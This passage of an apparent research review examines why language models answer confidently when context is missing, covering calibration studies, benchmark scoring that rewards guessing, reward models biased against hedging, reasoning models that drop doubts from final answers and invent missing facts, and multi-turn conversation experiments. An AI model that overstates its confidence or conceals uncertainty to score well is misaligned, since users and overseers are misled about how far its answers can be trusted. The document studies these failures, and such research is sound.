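Van Buuren also measured the spread of the repeated answers, using entropy. Agreement depends only on how often the most common answer appears, while entropy depends on how often every answer appears. For example, if ten answers split evenly between two options, the entropy is 1 bit. If five answers agree and the other five are all different, the entropy is about 2.2 bits, though the top answer's share is 50 percent in both cases. One would expect the second pattern from a model that fills in missing information in many different ways.

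One of van Buuren's questions was about the theme of Super Bowl 50. GPT-4o mini answered "Golden anniversary" every time when it had the passage. Without it, the answers included "Legacy Game", "Celebration of Champions" and "Broncos vs. Panthers". Across the sample, spread grew steadily as the passage shrank, and it predicted accuracy somewhat better than agreement did. With half the passage left, spread accounted for 24 percent of the variation in accuracy and agreement for 19 percent.

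That advantage is modest, and spread has two drawbacks. A user would need some way to convert an entropy of 2.2 bits into a chance of being right. Spread also misses consistent mistakes like the one about the AFC, and van Buuren found such mistakes on 41 of the 400 questions.

A model's token probabilities can differ sharply from the confidence it states. In the test with the correct option removed, Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97 percent but assigned an average probability of 28 percent to the letter it chose. That is close to a blind guess, which would give each of the four options 25 percent. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86 percent and assigned an average probability of 88 percent, so checking its token probabilities wouldn't have revealed any additional uncertainty.

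Some evidence suggests that token probabilities are related to a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well two measures predicted when a model would abstain: the probabilities behind its answer and the strength of the evidence, as set by the experimenters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probabilities scored 0.84 and the strength of the evidence scored 0.80. Combining them barely improved the prediction. If abstention depends mainly on the probabilities, a model is likely to answer whenever they are high, even when they are high for a bad reason, as in the arbitrator question.

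### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li and colleagues also tried to correct this fault. They took many versions of each problem, containing anywhere from almost none of the evidence to all of it, and had the model answer each version ten times. If it was right four times, the training target for that version was 0.4. They then trained a copy of the model to give a probability of A that matched the target, without telling it which version it was seeing.

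On the chain questions with the last paragraph missing, confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.16, much closer to the true 0.06. In the Hirschsprung case, it fell from 0.96 to 0.50 with the history alone and from 0.99 to 0.51 with the X-ray added. Both figures were still too high, but confidence now jumped to 0.97 when the biopsy arrived. Across four models and three collections, training cut the Brier score by 20 to 60 percent. (The team calculated the score against success rates instead of single outcomes, so its values aren't comparable with those in the invented example.)

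Training on incomplete versions of the problems was important to this result. When the team trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete problems only, the model learned which problems were hard, but its confidence followed changes in the evidence less closely. On MuSiQue, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.53 with this training and 0.67 with the full method.

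The skill transferred unevenly to new material. Training on emergency admissions for abdominal disease improved the model's Brier score on exam-style diagnoses from 0.27 to 0.19, although training on the exam-style cases lowered it to 0.11. But training on the exam-style cases worsened the score on the admissions from 0.12 to 0.17. A developer couldn't safely assume that a model trained this way on medicine would also notice missing details in tax questions.

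The method also doesn't change the model's replies. It produces a separate probability, and users would see no difference unless a product used that probability to decide whether to answer or ask for more information. The team prepared all the evidence in advance and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to live conversations or to models that reason at length before replying. None of the four studies tested the current leading models.

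### People with half the story

People don't reliably lower their confidence when information is missing either. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. Some participants read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

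Participants rated their information as equally adequate, and felt equally competent to decide, whether they had read one side or both. Those who had read one side were slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. About 55 percent of those who had read both sides favoured merging, compared with roughly 88 percent of those who had read only the arguments for it and 23 percent of those who had read only the arguments against.

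Half of the people who had read only one side then received the missing arguments. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, and they then favoured a merger about as often as the people who had read all the arguments from the start. They had been willing to change their minds, but nothing in the first article had indicated that arguments were missing.

Removing half of the arguments also removed all of the disagreement, so the extra confidence may have come from hearing a consistent story rather than from having less information. The case was also hypothetical and had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how far anyone's confidence exceeded their accuracy.

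A distinction that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew between the *strength* and *weight* of evidence helps separate the two effects. Strength is how clearly the evidence points one way, and weight is how much it can be trusted. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where strength is the warmth of the letter and weight is the credibility of the writer. Griffin and Tversky argued that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, which predicts that they will be overconfident when a small amount of evidence all points the same way.

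Suppose one cup holds dice with six white faces and four blue, and another holds dice with four white and six blue. Someone picks a cup at random and rolls its dice. Each white result multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly white cup by 6/4, or 1.5, and each blue result divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so five white results and no blue ones give odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent. Eleven white and six blue give the same odds. But when Griffin and Tversky asked people about samples like these, people's answers were 92.5 percent for the five-to-nothing sample and 64.5 percent for the eleven-to-six sample.

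Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the test with 111 people, real dice and payment for good bets. The bias remained, but the average gap between samples that should have had equal probabilities fell from about 21 points in the original to about 6. After allowing for people's attitudes to risk, the team found that people were underconfident even about the small, one-sided samples, though less so than about the large ones. The original figures therefore probably overstate how badly people judge when they have a reason to be careful.

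In another experiment in Tversky's report, students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted the stranger's choices and their own in a game where each player could cooperate or compete. They were almost equally confident in both sets of predictions, at 83 percent for the stranger and 84 percent for themselves, but they were right 68 percent of the time about the stranger and 81 percent about themselves.

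The language model examples look similar. Jay's first four messages contain nothing that counts against "3 hours", so the evidence is strong in Griffin and Tversky's sense, though there is little of it. The arbitrator question is similar, since both available paragraphs point toward the answer. But these cases don't show that models share the human bias. Nazzal varied how strongly the evidence pointed to a diagnosis, and Li and colleagues varied which pieces were present, but neither held the correct probability fixed while changing strength and weight, as in the dice example. That test would be easy to run on a language model. In related work, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) examines how models combine evidence by comparing their answers with exact probabilities. Even if a model gave the same lopsided answers as people, the cause could be different.

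One direct comparison suggests that people and models revise their confidence differently. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and guessing what a drawing showed. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates towards their real scores, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident if they changed at all. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified about 14. The study took two years, and the chatbots it tested are now old. It also didn't withhold any information, so it doesn't show how either group would respond to a missing detail.

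## Why models answer when they could ask or abstain

A model that lacks a detail can ask for it, decline to answer, or answer and state its assumptions. Models sometimes ask, but when those in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) answered an underspecified request, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. This count came from a text search, which may have missed unusual wordings. Of the 471 answers, 52 percent were wrong. These wrong answers contained a hedge about as often as wrong answers to complete questions did (27 percent against 22 percent).

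Models answer when they could ask or abstain partly because their confidence often stays high when information is missing. But a model may also have some internal signal that information is missing and answer anyway. Researchers have offered several explanations. Most concern how developers train and test models, and one concerns the mechanism inside a trained model. More than one can be true, since training produces the mechanism.

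### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know".
- Under that scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.
- Developers choose models and training methods partly by their test scores.
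- Development therefore favours models that guess.

A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the test's instructions. If c is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

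This is positive only when c is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70 percent chance scores −0.2 and the 20 percent guess scores −2.2.

The claim about tests is well supported. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, gives a little credit for admitting uncertainty.

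*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) updates the argument with an experiment that shows how such scores can discourage caution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions twice each, and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would rank the more error-prone version higher. With a one-point penalty for each error, the cautious version of GPT-5 scored 0.28 and the original 0.05.

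Better evidence that incentives cause guessing comes from changing the reward during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, full reward for expressing uncertainty as well as for answering correctly. The model then abstained on 55 percent of the factual questions in PopQA and 28 percent of the hard science questions in GPQA. It mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong, so its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22 to 40 percent on PopQA and from 49 to 61 percent on GPQA. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

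These experiments show that rewards can change models' habit of answering when they could ask or abstain. They don't show whether accuracy scores created that habit. The models might have learned it from their training examples, before anyone used a leaderboard to choose between them.

Telling a model about the penalty doesn't reliably work either. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 did abstain more when the stated threshold was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points they still scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate further, but lowered it by less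 than one percentage point. The models barely reacted to the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct. They seem to have responded to the wording of the instruction without weighing the risk, which fits a learned habit better than a calculated decision.

The grading argument concerns factual questions, and only part of it applies when context is missing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, giving the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover that case, because no one could tell from the prompt and reply alone that anything went wrong.

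The scoring rule carries over because its formula works for any cause of doubt, and right-or-wrong tests also give no credit for a clarifying question. In the example of Jay's fourth message, "3 hours" had an invented 0.6 chance of being right. Ordinary scoring favours answering, which has an expected score of 0.6, over holding back, which scores 0. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering falls to (0.6 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6, so the model should hold back.

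But it will hold back only if it estimates its chances of being right at 0.6. If it silently assumes that no other details matter, it estimates them at 0.99, so its expected score is 0.96 and it answers. Penalizing wrong answers on ordinary test questions wouldn't correct this, because those questions are mostly complete and the assumption is nearly always true. The penalties would teach caution about obscure facts, but teaching caution about missing details would also require incomplete questions, with credit for identifying what is missing.

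### Raters who prefer assured replies

In preference training, people compare replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The main model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident replies to hedged ones of equal quality, or the reward model gives confident replies higher scores, the main model will learn to sound confident.

Early evidence supported this. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the people who rated replies for training data tended to mark down expressions of uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2024) reported that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whether or not the answer was good.

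Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a prominent ranking, by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A reward model should rank the answers in this order: plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, plain wrong. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

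Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones. The reward models then tended to prefer plain answers on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers where they couldn't, a more useful preference that the bias had masked.

That experiment used complete questions and a vague hedge, though. Jay learns nothing about melting from "I'm not entirely sure", so a rater might reasonably find it unhelpful but welcome "3 hours, if he doesn't lose any". The bias against hedging may or may not extend to a stated assumption or a good question.

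There is also evidence that preference training can make models abstain more. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones a model shouldn't answer directly, and it counts asking for clarification as abstaining. The paper tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The smaller version abstained on 43 percent of the unanswerable questions after supervised fine-tuning and 53 percent after preference training. The larger version went from 57 to 67 percent. Some of Tülu's training data came from the same source as part of the benchmark, which may have raised its scores.

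Moon also found that preference training increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 points across four model families, including Tülu 3. Preference training can therefore make a model more likely to abstain but also more overconfident in the options it picks.

When a question's context lacked a key detail, the smaller Tülu model abstained less after training than the base model had. The sharp drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few incomplete prompts. If nearly every example pairs a question with a full answer, a model can learn to treat questions as complete, even if no rater dislikes uncertainty.

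### Rewards that stop at the next reply

A clarifying question is useful because it leads to a better answer later. If training scores only the next reply, the question gets no credit for that answer, and the model learns to answer at once. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) and *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) both make this argument. The 2024 paper attributes the problem to the annotation process, in which people judge single replies and can miss their value to the whole conversation.

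For Jay's fourth message, scoring only the next reply gives "3 hours" an average of 0.6 and "Do any of them melt?" zero. After the user answers that question, however, the model could respond with about a 99 percent chance of being right. If the reward covers the whole conversation, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for taking up the user's time with an extra message is less than 0.39 points.

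The advantage of asking is smaller if users correct mistakes. Suppose half of the wrong answers prompt the user to mention the melting, and the model then gets it right. Answering first would end well about 80 percent of the time, and asking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for asking were below 0.19. Rewarding the whole conversation can therefore still favour guessing when users readily correct errors. It favours asking most when users can't tell that the answer is wrong.

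*CollabLLM* simulates how a conversation might continue after each candidate reply and rewards the reply for its effect on the outcome. Models trained with this method did better than those trained in the usual way, which suggests that longer-term rewards help. The result doesn't establish that short-term rewards caused models to answer when they could ask or abstain.

One weakness of this explanation is that a person who rates a single reply can still recognise a good question. An experienced editor can tell, without seeing the rest of the conversation, that "Who is this for?" is a better response to "Write me a speech" than a generic speech. The explanation holds only if raters fail to look ahead or are told to reward completeness.

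Rewarding a model only for its next reply also can't explain why it so rarely states its assumptions. Adding "if he doesn't lose any" takes no extra turn, and the user still gets an answer immediately, so this reward gives the model no reason to leave those words out.

### Training to reason

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often train them on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the final answer. Those problems have solutions, so a model gets no reward for saying that one can't be solved. It may learn to give an answer whatever the problem.

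*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers built them. The table gives their average results.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Yes | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Yes | 80% | 43% |

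Both models became slightly more accurate and much less likely to abstain, with abstention rates falling by 20 points in one and 28 in the other. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. Its errors could affect small differences but are unlikely to account for falls this large.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained no more often, and on some datasets less often. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer, and it sometimes invented the missing facts and carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

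The results on missing context vary widely. To make incomplete mathematics problems, the team deleted everything before the final question. In Jay's case, that would leave only the question of how long he needs to reach 60 snowballs. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91 percent of these problems, and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on about 95 percent. But models almost never abstained on medical questions with all the patient details removed, perhaps because the questions were multiple-choice and a list of options may encourage a model to pick one. Neither test resembles Jay's fourth message, which gives enough information for a calculation and leaves out only a complication.

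Reasoning training itself may reduce abstention less than the table suggests. In Tülu 3, the stage that rewarded checkable answers lowered average abstention by only 1 or 2 points. The two models whose abstention fell sharply had learned mainly by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, which may have taught them always to finish with an answer. The reasoning model o1 abstained on 66 percent of unanswerable questions overall, close to the 69 percent for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

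All these models are also old. The leading models that Artificial Analysis tested in autumn 2026 differed widely in how often they guessed. All of them probably had reasoning training, which suggests that such training doesn't force a model to guess.

### What happens inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes *features* inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default when a user asks a question, and pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. Features for familiar people and things suppress this group.

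When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the model's default response, "I can't answer", and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, the default stays active and the model declines to answer. This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, because the name alone may be enough to suppress the default.

This explains some invented facts well, but Jay's problem contains no unfamiliar name. The missing information is a sentence the user hasn't written, so the model can't classify it as familiar or unfamiliar. A familiar type of problem might even suppress the default as a familiar name does, though this is conjecture.

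In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on a wider range of missing information. Some questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several linked facts but lacked one of the supporting documents. Before a model wrote anything, the team compared its score for the most likely first token of an ordinary answer with its score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". The difference, which they call the margin, predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in about 98 percent of cases.

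The margin tended to be lower when information was missing. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81 percent of the time on average. But the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the margin to a small share of each network's parts, typically about 5 percent. The parts that favour answering act in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. When a small program used the activity of these parts to decide whether to answer, it was correct 12.2 points more often than the margin was, so the models contained useful information that their replies didn't reflect.

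The team found that multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by 1,000 barely reduced the number of unsupported answers, which suggests that weakness is not their only problem. A model must also identify what is missing before it can ask for it, and that is harder than detecting that a question is probably unanswerable. Two of the three collections involve missing text, but their gaps, like the one in the question about Ali's arbitrator, are easier to notice than Jay's.

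### When answering is the better choice

Answering an incomplete request can be reasonable. According to the 2024 paper on conversational priors, more than a quarter of the queries in a public collection of chat logs were highly underspecified. A model that asked for clarification every time would delay all of these requests, though many of the users would have been happy with the obvious reading.

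Researchers can overestimate how much context a request needs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) built conversations that reveal a task one condition at a time, and labelled the point at which the model had enough to answer. Eight people checked the labels and found that they systematically treated some conditions as necessary when those conditions only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A model that answered before those conditions arrived would have looked premature, even though its assumptions were sound.

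Unnecessary caution can also make people reject good answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59 percent of an AI partner's wrong answers when it didn't hedge, and 34 percent when the researchers added hedges to exactly those answers. When hedges followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, it also hedged some correct answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87 to 49 percent. The differences between hedging this way and not hedging weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows why a developer might hesitate to add hedges everywhere.

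These points do little to justify the models' defaults in *Wrong with Confidence*, which had a 52 percent error rate. They also don't justify hiding the assumption, since "3 hours, if he doesn't lose any" states it and still gives a direct answer to a user who wants one.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Whether a model states its assumptions helps distinguish between explanations that otherwise predict the same behaviour. Right-or-wrong grading and short-term rewards both discourage questions, but neither gives a model much reason to omit an assumption, since most graders would still mark an answer correct if it stated one. A bias among raters could explain the omission, as could training examples that never state assumptions.

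Researchers could distinguish those two causes by having reward models score pairs of replies to incomplete requests, identical except that one reply states its assumption. If the reward models score that reply higher, the training examples are the more likely cause.

A developer could test the grading explanation by training two copies of a model with the same error penalties, one on complete questions only and the other on a mixture of complete and incomplete ones. If the first copy also learned to hold back when a user omits a detail, the explanation would extend to missing context. Li and colleagues' work on confidence gives some reason to doubt that the first copy would learn this, because their model's confidence followed the evidence less closely after training on complete problems alone.

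Testing every released stage of a model on problems like Jay's would show when the habit appears. If the model began asking fewer questions and stating fewer assumptions during supervised fine-tuning, that would point to the training examples. A later drop would point to preference or reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* compared the stages of Tülu 3 in this way, but many of its incomplete questions have much more obvious gaps than Jay's.

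Testing the internal explanation requires conversations in which the missing information arrives partway through. *Knowing When Not to Answer* introduces a well-suited set of 423 conversations about arithmetic, short programs and simple descriptive sentences. Each user message is labeled by whether the model has enough information to answer at that point. About a fifth of the conversations supply all the needed information early, so a program can't get the labels right just by counting messages.

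If a program reading the model's internal activity could distinguish Jay's fourth message from his fifth before the melting came up, it would have to rely on hints that more was coming, such as messages arriving one fragment at a time. Such a signal would suggest that the model has grounds for caution and that better rewards could teach it to use them. Without one, a penalty for wrong answers would do little until the model had learned which details tend to be missing.

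## What happens when a request arrives over several turns

Users often send part of a request, read the reply, and then add what they left out. The context may be insufficient for the first few turns and sufficient by the last, so a model that answers too early can still recover. For example, it could answer "3 hours" to the fourth message of the snowball problem and "5 hours" to the fifth. Most research on requests that arrive gradually measures whether models recover this way, and models often fail to.

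The best-known evidence comes from the study that supplied the snowball problem. Laban and colleagues compared how models performed when given the same instructions in one message and over several. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The sharded-conversation experiment

The team took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests, 90 to 120 for each of six tasks. The models had to write Python functions, database queries, commands for apps and captions for tables, solve school maths problems, and summarise about twenty documents with citations. A language model split each instruction into pieces, called shards, which the researchers then checked and edited by hand. One instruction, which asked for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, became five messages, starting with "Let's make a 35-min playlist".

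Each model received each instruction in three conditions:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a list.
- **Sharded:** at most one new shard per turn.

The concatenated condition is the control. Splitting an instruction changes its wording and might lose information, and either could lower a model's score even without a conversation. When the models received all the shards together, they kept 95.1 percent of their full performance on average, so these effects explain little of any larger loss. The team had already discarded instructions whose concatenated score fell below 80 percent of the full score in trial runs, so this result applies to the instructions that remained and might not hold for others.

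In most of the tasks, GPT-4o mini played the user. It had the complete instruction and chose whichever shard best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked whether any snowballs melt could get an answer. The models were not told that more information would follow. Whenever a reply contained an answer, the system extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no shards left, and the model's best answer determined its score.

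On problems with a single right answer, the score measures how often a model reached that answer at any point in the conversation. A model that says "3 hours" and later corrects itself to "5 hours" gets full marks, as does one that guesses a missing detail correctly, so the scores don't show how often models answered too early.

The team tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest available. They ran each model ten times on each instruction in each condition, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

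### How much the models lost

All 15 models did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. The table averages their scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| App commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

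Laban and colleagues report an average relative drop of 39 percent, meaning that the models kept 61 percent of their full scores on average. The average score fell from 66.5 to 39.6, a loss of 27 points. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90 to 65 percent, but the scores in its main table don't average to those figures.

Stronger models lost about as large a share of their scores as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78 to 47, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43 to 25. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the rest.

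The team also measured how well a model can do and how consistently it does so. For each instruction, *aptitude* is the 90th-percentile score, roughly the second-best of the ten runs. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or roughly between a good run and a bad one. From the full to the sharded condition, average aptitude fell by 16 percent, from about 76 to 65 points, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, from about 24 to 50 points.

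Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, so a moderate fall in the chance of success appears almost entirely as unreliability. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only six of ten when the instruction is sharded. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100, because its second-best run is still correct, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The measures do show that the models could often still solve these problems over several turns, but a user usually has only one conversation and can't count on it succeeding.

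Giving one small fact per message may seem unnatural, so the team tested whether this caused the problem. They took 31 instructions, each split into eight shards, and also grouped the shards into fewer, larger messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when everything came in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 32, 45 and 56.

Much of the harm therefore appeared as soon as the request was split in two. Laban and colleagues conclude that the size of the pieces makes little difference after that, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising as the request was split further. Most instructions in the study had three to five shards, and these 31 were more complex, so splitting a simpler request into two messages might do less harm.

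### Four possible causes

In an appendix, Laban and colleagues suggest four reasons for the drop:

- **Early answers.** Models offer a complete solution too soon and fill the gaps with assumptions that conflict with later messages.
- **Reliance on earlier answers.** Models build on their old attempts when they should start again, and the answers grow. Even the correct Python functions were 27 percent longer in sharded conversations than in the full condition.
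- **Neglect of the middle turns.** In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 percent of citations were to documents from that turn and 13 percent to documents from the first. Only 8 percent were to documents from the second turn, and the same for the third.
- **Long replies.** Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said.

Models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. These averages cover only Python and maths, because on the other tasks the models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn.

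This doesn't prove that early answers cause the worse results, because the conversations may have differed in other ways. For example, some instructions may both lead models to answer early and be hard to get right. A model that first answers late also has more information, so its first answer is more likely to be right, but that can't easily explain the whole difference. Models that answered early could try again once they had the same information, and their best attempt counted.

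The way conversations ended could also exaggerate the pattern. A correct answer stopped the conversation, so if the team counted only the turns that took place, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth of its conversation. A better test would randomly assign a model to answer early or late on the same instruction. Experiments that edit a model's earlier replies come closer to this.

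The evidence on long replies rests on a better comparison, because the team ranked the ten runs of each model on each instruction by reply length. The fifth of runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. On app commands, however, the shortest replies did worst. Even with this comparison, length may be a symptom rather than a cause, since a conversation that starts badly might lead to both long replies and a wrong answer.

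### Newer models

Laban's team has since repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, reports that the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent. The models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10 to 20 percent.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes the loss as the difference between the sharded and concatenated conditions, but the original 39 percent loss was measured against the full condition. Against the concatenated condition, it would have been about 36 percent.

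*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Li team that studied confidence) tested five models on the same tasks. When the instructions were spread over several turns instead of given in one message, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points, even though Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 points, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Scores for database queries and app commands fell in all five models, while scores for summaries fell least.

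Comparing Luna's 13.7-point loss with the original study's 27-point average would exaggerate the progress. GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original study but only 19 in the newer one, so much of the difference comes from changes in the test. The newer study used the least random setting and scored only the final answer. The scoring change should, if anything, have increased the loss, because a model no longer got credit for a correct answer earlier in the conversation. The fairest comparison is within the newer study, where Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

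Some models lose very little on other kinds of question. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used 750 questions whose answers require several linked facts. A simulated user revealed the clues one at a time, and at each turn a retrieval system searched a collection of documents and passed what it found to the model. The study covered ten models, seven retrieval systems and a version without retrieval, in 1.5 million conversations.

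The team scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. When the search used everything the user had written so far, the average score fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest whether or not the request was split over several turns, but the split lowered its score by 5.4 points. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability nearly doubled, so its result on any one question depended more on luck.

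With retrieval, putting the clues in a single list (the concatenated condition) lowered scores by 5.8 points on average. Spreading them over several turns regained about 0.6 points, so the list accounted for more than the whole loss. Handa and Azad explain that rewording a question can make a search miss useful documents, while each new turn gives the system another chance to find them. Without retrieval, the models lost 4 points, of which only 1.5 came from spreading the clues over several turns.

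However, those extra searches seem to have hidden that the models were worse at combining evidence when the request arrived over several turns. When the models found all the supporting documents in both the full and sharded versions, they still scored 11.6 points lower on the sharded version.

### A task that shows no drop

Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translating ten German sentences into English. In the sharded version, the user supplied two more sentences at each turn, and the model translated all the sentences it had received so far. GPT-4o scored 35.9 in the full condition and 40.9 in the sharded one, while GPT-4o mini scored 41.7 and 42.1.

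The likely reason is that the model has enough context to translate each sentence when it arrives, so the translation usually stays correct when the next one comes. In the snowball problem, by contrast, the last message changes the rate at which Jay gains snowballs, so the model must replace the whole answer. A conversation can therefore have several turns without causing the drop, as long as later messages add work without changing the answers to earlier ones.

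The test covered only two models and scored translations by how closely their wording matched a reference. That measure could miss mistakes that depend on several sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. The result still helps identify which requests are at risk. A user who asks for five separate facts over five turns has less reason to worry than one who adds a fifth requirement to a program.

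### Users who change their minds

In the original experiment, later messages only add information, but people also change what they want. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs and then says "Actually, make it 40". The model's earlier answer may have been right for the earlier request. If the model fails after this message, it fails because of old information that no longer applies, even though the context is sufficient.

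In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations with three kinds of change to the user's request. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the city to Brooklyn, or stop searching and ask to book a table. Every conversation ended with a complete task from an existing test, so that test's checker could score the final answer.

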